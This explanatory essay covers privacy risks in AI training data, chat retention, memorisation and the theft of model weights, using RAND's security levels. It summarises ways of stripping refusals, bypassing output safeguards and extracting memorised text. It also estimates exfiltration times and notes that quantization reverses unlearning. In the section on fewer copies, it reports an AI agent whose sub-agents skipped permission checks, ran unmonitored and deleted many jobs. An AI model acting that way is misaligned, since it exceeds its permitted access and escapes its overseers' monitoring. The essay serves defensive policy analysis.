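The table of addresses gives people some protection, because once someone takes a picture down, later users can't fetch it from that address. In the auditors' sample, 21.4% of the links no longer worked, although all of them had worked two years earlier. About a fifth of those links failed because the site refused access. One site that now requires a login accounts for 0.4% of the sample, which suggests about 50 million images in the full dataset. Anyone who downloaded those images earlier may still have them, and the captions remain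 in the table for everyone to read.

Hong and colleagues criticise the table because every download sends a new crawler to the original sites, where it may fetch pictures their owners no longer want copied. The crawler ignores the file that websites use to exclude crawlers, though it respects a tag attached to an individual image. But a fixed archive of pictures would be worse for most people, because deleting a picture from the original site would never remove it from the archive.

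The law can deal with CommonPool's users more easily than with the thieves in earlier cases. An EU company that trains a model on the dataset is collecting personal data, so it needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR, which has no general exemption for data that are already public. Purpose limits also apply to the company, as they did to the drug company that bought the clinic's list. In practice, though, a person would have to discover that they were in the dataset and then write to every developer that might have it. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same design, one of its creators answered that the website hosting the images was responsible.

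American state laws restrict developers less. California, Oregon and Maryland all exempt "publicly available" information, which weakens the Maryland law's limit on collection in this setting. Hong and colleagues argue that the exemption cannot cover indiscriminate scraping, because the laws require a reasonable basis for believing that the person made the data public, and a crawler cannot check this. Their argument is convincing for a Social Security number on an image-hosting site, but less so for a CV that its owner posted for any employer to see.

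Breach notification laws are also a poor fit for CommonPool. If thieves copied the dataset from a company's servers, the company could owe notices to millions of people it could not identify and had no address for.

### Chats kept for training

AI companies also train models on what their users type, which gives them a reason to keep it longer. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company keeps new and resumed chats with its Claude models for up to five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days if not. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to choose. The change covers personal accounts, including paid ones, but not services for businesses, governments and schools. Anthropic says it filters or obscures sensitive data and does not sell users' data.

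At the 2% yearly risk of theft assumed earlier, a chat kept for five years has an almost 10% chance of being in the company's files during a theft, compared with about 0.2% for a chat kept for 30 days. Users who allow training therefore accept a larger risk, though many may not have thought about it. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that Anthropic used to train on chats only if users switched the setting on, and now does so unless they switch it off.

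A user who changes their mind can delete a chat, and Anthropic will then leave it out of future training. Deletion does not alter a model already trained on the chat.

A court can override even a firm promise to delete data. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep those of free and individual paying users, who were not parties to the case. Most business customers were exempt.

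OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep some of the chats it had already stored. In January 2026 a district judge upheld a further order requiring it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Under the GDPR, a "legal obligation" to keep data has to come from EU or member-state law, so an American order does not by itself satisfy storage limitation. A company that receives one may have to violate either the order or the GDPR. It avoids this conflict only for chats it never stored or had deleted before the order arrived.

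### The breach at Mercor

In spring 2026, a thief stole data from Mercor, a start-up that hires experts to produce training data for AI companies. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the experts dated 25 June, dates the access to 24 to 30 March. Somebody had put malware into LiteLLM, free software that connects applications to AI services, and used it to get into Mercor's systems and download data.

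The size of the theft is less certain. According to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes. *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic, Confirms Data Breach* (Alger, 2026) cites a reported four terabytes, including database records, source code and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor's letter doesn't include a total, and the space for the types of data each recipient lost is blank in the public copy.

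Mercor offered two years of credit monitoring, which would not help much with a stolen video of someone's face and voice. Workers had sued by 22 April over both the collection and the exposure of their data, as Bindley (2026) reported in *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*. Mercor knew who its experts were and could write to them, which nobody can do for the people in CommonPool. Hugging Face, the platform that distributes CommonPool, also had an intrusion in July 2026, but anyone can download the CommonPool table without breaking in.

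### What a trained model remembers

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts the training data. Sometimes the weights store a piece of the data so precisely that the model can reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. A model that has memorised someone's address contains another copy of it, and deleting the training data does not remove that copy.

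Researchers have known for years that AI models can reproduce their training data. In 2021 a team recovered hundreds of memorised passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, including one person's name, phone number and postal address. In 2023 another team got ChatGPT to reproduce training data by asking it to repeat a single word forever, and about 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details. In another 2023 study, researchers generated 175 million pictures with the image model Stable Diffusion, using the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, and recovered about a hundred of those images.

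Cooper and colleagues measured memorisation more precisely in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They went through dozens of books and gave each model 50 tokens of text at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Then they calculated the probability that the model would continue with the next 50 tokens exactly as printed. If t₁ to t₅₀ are the correct tokens, that probability is

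p = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(t₅₀ | t₁, …, t₄₉)

with every factor also depending on the prompt. For p to reach 50%, the model has to give the correct token an average probability of nearly 99% at each step, which hardly happens by luck.

By that standard, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book, while an older Llama model of similar size had memorised 4.4%. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel.

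A likely reason for the difference between the books is repetition, since fans quote Harry Potter all over the web. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, language models generated it about a thousand times as often as a passage that appeared once. Most people's personal data, like the text of *Sandman Slim*, are repeated less often than Harry Potter. People are at greater risk if their details appear on many pages, as with public figures and the victims of a breach whose stolen file others have reposted.

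Even a low probability can be a risk. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a passage on each try, someone who tries a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. But the researchers already had the books, so they could supply the right prompt and recognise the right answer. A stranger looking for someone else's diagnosis would not have the original text to help with either. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a model stores than of what a criminal could learn from it.

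### Does a model contain personal data?

If a model's weights contain personal data, anyone in the EU who stores the model for their work is processing those data, and the people the data describe can demand access, correction or deletion. European authorities have disagreed about whether weights contain personal data.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and records how they relate to each other, and no single weight refers to a person. The authority accepted that models sometimes produce true details about real people, but did not think this proved that the model stored them. It also thought extracting data could take disproportionate effort. On this view, a person can object to what a company's chatbot writes about them but has no claim on the model itself, and unlawful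 training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different position that December in Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities have to judge each one. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract a person's training data from it, or obtain the data through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means reasonably likely to be used. If a model is not anonymous, unlawful training can make its later use unlawful too.

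The Harry Potter result makes it hard to maintain that models store nothing, because no one would get long passages of a novel out of a set of statistics that didn't contain them in some form. Hamburg's point about effort is stronger, because it may well be true for a person who appears in the training data once. The Board's test allows for both possibilities, but a developer can hardly show that the risk is insignificant for each of millions of people, most of whom it can't name.

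Courts have split over the same question in copyright cases. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine songs, which they had memorised. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because its weights did not store them. Both were first-instance rulings on different models under different laws.

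The answer matters most when someone steals a model. Under the Board's approach, the theft of weights that contain memorised addresses is a data breach that the developer may have to report, whereas under Hamburg's it is only a theft of software.

### The EU's proposal on AI training

Developers often rely on legitimate interests as their legal ground for training AI on personal data, but it is disputed whether they can. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would add a new Article 88c to the GDPR confirming that they can.

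In April 2026 the member states opposed the new article in a draft described in Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By 21 October they had approved a version now numbered Article 88bis. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), companies could process personal data to develop or run an AI system on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. People would have the right to object, whichever legal ground the company used.

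The exception is narrower for sensitive data such as diagnoses. It covers them only if they end up in the training set incidentally, and a company that finds them must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep them out of the model's output and prevent them from reaching third parties.

The campaign group noyb argues in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) that the text would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, and that its safeguards repeat duties companies already have. KIberblick's reading is less drastic, because a company that relies on legitimate interests still has to weigh them against the person's own. That reading seems closer to the wording, but noyb has reason to worry that authorities will take the new article as a sign that the weighing should favour companies.

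The two also differ on Germany's vote. noyb writes that Germany supported the AI provision. KIberblick, following Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, lists Germany, Austria and Estonia among the countries that voted against the whole position. Both could be true, because the German government's main complaint was about trade secrets.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. In October, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's camps were still far apart.

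The proposal would change little for data that have already leaked. A right to object is useful if people know, before training, that a company has their data. The duty to block sensitive output depends on the developer running the model. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot control what other people's copies produce. Publishing weights that contain a memorised diagnosis may itself count as passing the data to third parties.

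### Which remedies survive copying

Developers and authorities have several ways to keep personal data out of a model or remove it later. How much protection each method gives after someone has made a copy depends mainly on whether the developer used it beforehand.

| Remedy | If someone has copied the dataset | If someone has copied the model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering before release and training | Protects what the filter removed | Protects what the filter removed |
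| Deduplication | Little help, since one copy of each item remains | Makes extraction less likely |
| Differentially private training | No help | The guarantee still holds |
| Unlearning | No help | No effect on earlier copies |
| Blocking certain outputs | No help | The new holder can remove the block |
| Order to delete | Works only against holders the authority can find | Works only against holders the authority can find |

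Filtering is the only method in the table that protects people in both cases, and even a crude filter can remove little of the dataset. The auditors' keyword search for CVs flagged 3,770 entries, and more than three-quarters of those they could download were not usable CVs of real people. A compiler who deleted all 3,770 would still lose only 0.03% of the sample. The same search would miss many CVs, including most of those in other languages, so some people would remain exposed. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025) also found that removing some people's details could cause a model to memorise other people's. Incomplete filtering is still better than none, but a developer should test the model again after each removal.

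Deduplication helps because models are far more likely to memorise repeated text. It has to compare documents by content, because comparing addresses would miss many copies. Twenty of the 168 CVs were on more than one image-hosting site, each time under a different address. Removing duplicates does not reduce the number of people in the dataset, so someone who steals it would still learn nearly as much.

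Differentially private training applies differential privacy to the weights by adding noise while the model learns. This is the strongest protection for a stolen or published model, because nothing anyone does with the weights can weaken the guarantee. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-weight language model trained this way, with an ε of at most 2. When its developers prompted it with 50 tokens from training documents, they detected no memorisation of the next 50.

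However, the guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, so it is weaker for somebody whose address appears in a hundred documents. VaultGemma was also only about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. A hospital might accept the lower capability in a model trained on patients' records, but a company competing to sell the best chatbot would not unless a law required it.

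Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The reliable method is to retrain the model without that data, which is expensive for a large model. A developer can reduce the cost by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and retraining only the affected one, but the combined models are usually less accurate. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights, and they often hide information without removing it. Zhang and colleagues tested several of these methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, first published in 2024. After unlearning, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored the weights with less precision, which is a routine way to make a model run on smaller computers. Someone who does this to their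 own copy could therefore undo much of the unlearning by accident.

Blocks on output are weaker still. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported that they had extracted most of the first Harry Potter book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. They had to bypass the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and recovered only 4% of the book before it refused to continue. So a company can make extraction much harder when people use the model through its own service, but the block doesn't stop someone who has the weights and can run them without it.

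Authorities can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. The company had to delete those pictures and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Losing a model is a severe penalty, since a model can be worth more than its training data, so developers have a reason to check their sources before training. The European Data Protection Board also accepts that authorities may order a company to delete a model.

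It could work against Everalbum because the company was known and the FTC could hold it to the settlement. LAION-5B had already spread when its creators withdrew it in December 2023, after a researcher found links to child sexual abuse images in it. They published a cleaned version the following August, but developers who had downloaded the original could keep it. If a model's weights have been published, an authority can order the developer and the hosting platform to stop distributing them, which slows new copying. To remove the personal data completely, the authority would have to act before publication, when the people in the training data seldom know they have anything to complain about.

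## Theft of AI model weights: OpenAI and Anthropic on the RAND scale

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their most capable models. They run the models on computers they control and sell access over the internet, which lets them enforce rules on use. A thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere and ignore those rules, just as a thief who copies a clinic's database can ignore the clinic's stated purposes for the data.

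Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can block some answers, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to models they had no permission to use, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then the contractors had been able to reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, so hosting a model lets the developer stop misuse it knows about but does not guarantee that it will notice.

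A developer can't enforce its usage policy on a stolen copy, because the thief never agreed to the policy and has no account to close. The stolen model would at first still refuse to help with a bioweapon, because developers train refusals into the weights. But in 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed nearly all refusals from Meta's Llama 2, a chat model with 70 billion weights, using one graphics processor and less than $200.

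Running a stolen model is far cheaper than training one. RAND (2024), an American research institute, cites an estimate of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens. Some models have also memorised personal data, which a thief would get with the weights.

Hosting protects the public but reduces users' privacy somewhat. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who would prefer it to keep nothing, because a hacking campaign may be visible only across many requests that look harmless individually. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) compares this to the ordinary case for keeping security logs. However, keeping the data also means that more conversations could be stolen.

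### The LLaMA leak of 2023

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for a copy under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people were already sharing the files through BitTorrent, which has no central server to remove them from.

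RAND counts this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and says there has arguably been one other. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models.

Meta's licence kept some force after the leak. An identifiable company had good reason not to build a product on the leaked weights, while anonymous users could ignore the licence. Privacy rules can likewise still restrain an insurer that holds stolen personal data, because a regulator can fine it, but not a gang that the regulator can't find.

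In June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta that its leaked model, LLaMA, could help people create spam and malware and commit fraud. The most visible uses of the model were research and hobby projects, though nobody could monitor the copies. In July Meta released a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so the weights had lost most of their value within five months of the leak. LLaMA was too weak for its leak to show how much harm the theft of a very dangerous model would do.

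### Five levels of protection

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. Strong defences against one do not make up for weak defences against another. The report defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop, and suggests measures for reaching them. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below.

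| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor authentication, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted software for any use of the weights, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
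| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

OPM in 2014, with its password-only logins, would have failed SL1. So would Equifax in 2017, which missed a published fix.

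The step from SL3 to SL4 is large because state hackers can use attacks that others cannot. RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 attack methods infeasible for the attackers that SL3 should stop but feasible for states. A state may also know of several unpublished software flaws at once, so SL4 calls for four independent layers of defence. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The more recent *SL5 Standard for AI Security* begins to set out what that level requires of data centres.

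The levels are less exact than they look. RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND warns that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so placing a company on the scale takes judgement.

### The reviews of December 2026

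On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3 on the RAND scale (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

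Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable complaint about the finer grading, because an outsider can't easily check whether two people really have to approve each access to the weights, or whether a forgotten copy remains on an old server.

But the objection does little to rebut the main finding, because Anthropic had conceded most of it in August. In the weight security appendix of its *Risk Report* (2026), summarised in the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic said it had designed its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers with chains of previously unknown flaws, "out of scope", and added that no frontier developer could stop them.

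The concession about insiders also matters to whether Anthropic reaches SL3, since RAND includes insiders among the attackers that level should stop. RAND's main example is a disgruntled employee, who may be less capable than the insiders Anthropic means. Anthropic could be at SL3 if the level only requires stopping insiders like that employee. If it also requires stopping a trained spy on the staff, Anthropic's own description puts it below SL3.

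The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights, and hardware security keys. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them from the public version without saying which six. The secrecy is reasonable, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from settling the disagreement with RAND.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen named some of the steps. Companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees reach sensitive information, all of which could slow research. A company that does this alone risks falling behind its competitors, which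 is an argument for a legal requirement.

Rosen also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and expertise, but that alone would not make the companies safe. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* describes a reported intrusion into the networks of two agencies that already have classified information and a great deal of expertise.

### Four hours or 23 days

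Weights have one advantage over most personal data, which is that they are huge. RAND puts frontier models in the terabytes. If a file has size S and the connection carries data at rate r, copying it takes

t = S / r

A thief needs about 4.4 hours to copy two terabytes at one gigabit per second. If the developer caps outgoing data at one megabyte per second, the same theft takes about 23 days. The table compares these times with those for smaller files, assuming 100 bytes for each person's record.

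| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 23 days |
| All four LLaMA models | about 220 gigabytes | 29 minutes | 2.5 days |
| Basic identity data on 147 million people | 14.7 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 4 hours |
| Names and diagnoses of 10,000 patients | 1 megabyte | under 0.01 seconds | 1 second |

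A cap on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a model's weights for weeks would still let a thief take a clinic's much smaller patient list in a second. Clinics could not set the cap low enough to protect the list, because their staff have to send larger files every day.

An AI company is better placed because a hosted language model mainly sends out text, which takes up little space. At roughly four bytes per token, a megabyte per second carries 250,000 tokens per second, enough for a single installation to serve 5,000 people at once at 50 tokens per second each. A thief who used only a hundredth of that capacity to avoid notice would need more than six years to copy the model.

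The cap gives the developer time, which helps only if somebody notices the theft. Equifax's intruders took data for 76 days. At one megabyte per second, that would have been long enough to copy a two-terabyte model three times. A thief with enough access could also compress the weights before sending them. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the transfer to about six days, though it would make the model somewhat less accurate. The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

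RAND describes a "heated debate" among experts about whether a cap is practical. Some thought it would be very effective and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it would fail and severely harm that work. The answer depends largely on what the computers are used for. Serving a finished model sends out only a small amount of text at a time, but researchers train new versions, compare them and move them between data centres. At one megabyte per second, an authorised copy takes 23 days, just as a stolen one does. The developer therefore needs a faster route for its own transfers, and has to guard that route especially well.

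In May 2025, Anthropic had already announced protections aimed at non-state attackers, including limits on outgoing bandwidth. These limits protect a model's weights much better than the ideas behind it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) pointed out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some training methods. The undisclosed attacks on encryption that the NSA warned about in December may be similarly easy to steal, because if the mathematics fits in a few pages, a thief could copy it as easily as a list of patients.

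### Fewer copies and fewer people

Developers can apply data minimisation to model weights by keeping fewer copies. RAND's SL2 already requires companies to keep weights only on servers, but a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still have them on laptops. The formula for several holders of personal data also applies to copies of a model. If five copies are in separate places and each has a 2% chance of theft in a year, the chance of losing at least one is almost 10%.

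The number of people who can copy the weights matters in the same way. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts that number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Suppose each person with access independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of being bribed, blackmailed or tricked into helping a thief. The figure is invented to illustrate what the experts were arguing about.

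| People who can copy the weights | Chance that at least one helps a thief in a year | Chance that at least two do |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

The last column applies if the company requires two people to approve every copy. That rule helps far more with a group of 20 than with a group of 1,000, because a spy agency has a fair chance of recruiting two people out of 1,000. The agency might need only one if the second approver approves requests without checking them.

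RAND suggests a way to reduce the conflict with research. Most researchers need to run or adjust the model but don't need to copy its weights. Software could let a thousand people work with the weights while allowing only a few to copy them.

AI agents also have access now. Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that skipped permission checks, and none of them were under automated monitoring. The company found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Those who can reach the weights therefore include software acting on employees' behalf, as well as people. Anthropic also lists weight security among its safeguards against its own models misbehaving.

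### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer can limit what a thief gets from stolen weights by choosing what the model learns. If the model never learns how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a thief who steals the weights doesn't get that knowledge. The developer can't delete half the weights the way a shop can delete half its old orders, because the model needs nearly all of them.

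O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered text for one model. For the others, they first removed documents about biology that could help someone build a weapon. They flagged documents containing suspicious terms and, in some versions, used a small classifier to identify harmless ones to keep. The filtering increased the computation needed for training by less than 1%.

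The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. To simulate what a thief might do, the team then trained the filtered models on the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training with 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material, failed at least ten times sooner.

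Filtering the training data gives much better protection than a refusal that somebody can remove for $200. It also works better than unlearning did in experiments where routine compression brought back most of the "forgotten" knowledge, because a filtered model has no such knowledge to recover. The protection still has clear limits.

The most serious limitation is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for instance through a search tool. Deleting a patient's diagnosis may destroy the only record of it, but a paper on a virus is still in the library after the filter removes it from the training data. The filter therefore helps most against a thief who doesn't know which papers to look for or how to understand them.

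The models were also small, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. A much larger model might work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology. The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the models' training data, so a state with its own biologists could probably collect more.

The method also works better for some dangers than for others. A developer can remove papers on enhancing viruses and still sell a good general assistant, although vaccine researchers may find it less useful. It could hardly remove what a model needs for hacking, because finding flaws in software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it. Programming is one of the main things customers pay for. The clinic likewise can't remove its patients' diagnoses, because it needs them.

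### Where weights are unlike personal data

The comparison between weights and personal data breaks down in several places, and most of the differences make weights easier to protect.

| | Personal data | Weights of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Holders | Many organisations, often with little security staff | One developer and its cloud providers |
| Size of a damaging theft | Sometimes a few bytes | Usually hundreds of gigabytes or more |
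| How long a copy stays valuable | Years, or a lifetime | Perhaps months or a few years |
| Who suffers after a theft | Mainly the people in the file | The developer, and anyone the thief uses the model against |
| Getting much of the value without a break-in | Sometimes possible through data brokers | Possible through distillation |

A law to protect frontier model weights would have to change the behaviour of only a handful of companies, whereas a law to protect Social Security numbers has to change that of thousands of banks, clinics and shops. The AI companies can all pay for guards and special hardware, so OpenAI could at least afford to follow strict rules that would bankrupt a dentist.

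Model weights also become outdated, as the leaked LLaMA's did. Delaying a theft by two years would remove most of the stolen model's commercial value, though the same delay wouldn't help a patient whose diagnosis leaks. An outdated model can still be dangerous, because one that can guide someone through making a weapon today can do so in ten years unless defences have improved.

Distillation is harder to fit into the comparison. It means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to turn the smallest LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca. Later that year, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found that such imitations reproduced the larger model's style better than its knowledge.

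The method has since become a bigger worry for American developers, and a US agency warned about it in September 2026. The same month, Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies it accuses of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop distillation, because the material leaves as ordinary answers to customers. Anthropic treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attack if they also make the copying model measurably better at risky tasks. At 20,000 tokens per transcript, the whole set is about 800 megabytes, or 1/2,500 the size of the assumed model. Even at one megabyte per second, it would leave in under 15 minutes.

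Anthropic instead tries to make the answers less useful for training. It shows customers summaries of the model's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text the large one writes between actions. When Anthropic trained other models on the altered transcripts, those models improved clearly less at coding and hacking, while the results for biology were mixed. The company says the defence is "not yet highly robust" against people who try to bypass it.

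Anthropic also expects stealing weights to become more attractive as it gets harder to distil a model or open an account under a false name. The two methods are only partial substitutes, because a thief gets the original model while a distiller gets an imperfect copy and has to pay for training. Still, progress against distillation makes the lack of protection against theft by states more important.

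### The case for publishing weights

Some developers and researchers think companies should publish weights, at least for most models. RAND accepts that guarding particular copies has no value once a developer has published the weights. Isolated networks and two-person approval would then be an unnecessary expense.

Privacy is one argument for open models. In a working draft, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (ekr 2026) points out that people who use a hosted model have to send it their data and trust the company not to misuse it. A clinic that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't send patient records to anyone, so there is one fewer copy to steal and no log that a court could order a company to keep. The clinic still has to trust the model's developer, who could have trained it to misbehave. Rescorla therefore wants trustworthy developers to offer open models as well as hosted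 ones.

Open weights also let outsiders check companies' claims. Cooper and colleagues could measure how much of Harry Potter a model had memorised because Meta had published the weights, and the researchers who showed that unlearning was reversible also needed weights. With a hosted model, outsiders depend on the access the company gives them. Anthropic raised the same problem from the company's side when it complained about RAND's assessment.

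Supporters also doubt that secrecy prevents much harm. They ask how much harm one more open model would add when many already exist. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, is as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. If that is right, protecting Mythos 5 from theft does little to keep its hacking skills from criminals. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency used similar reasoning when it recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights instead of restricting the weights.

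That argument is convincing for models whose abilities are already widely available. It is weaker for the first model that can do something dangerous, since by definition no open model can do it yet. The title of CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) gives the two usual objections to open models, both of which follow from the developer's loss of control. Filtering the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, is one of the few safeguards a developer could expect to last in an open model.

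It seems reasonable to publish models that add little to what criminals can already get, and to guard the others until defences catch up. Companies and governments will disagree about which models belong in which group, and the tests for dangerous abilities are imperfect. Developers can't take back weights they have published, so publishing too early is harder to correct than publishing a year late.
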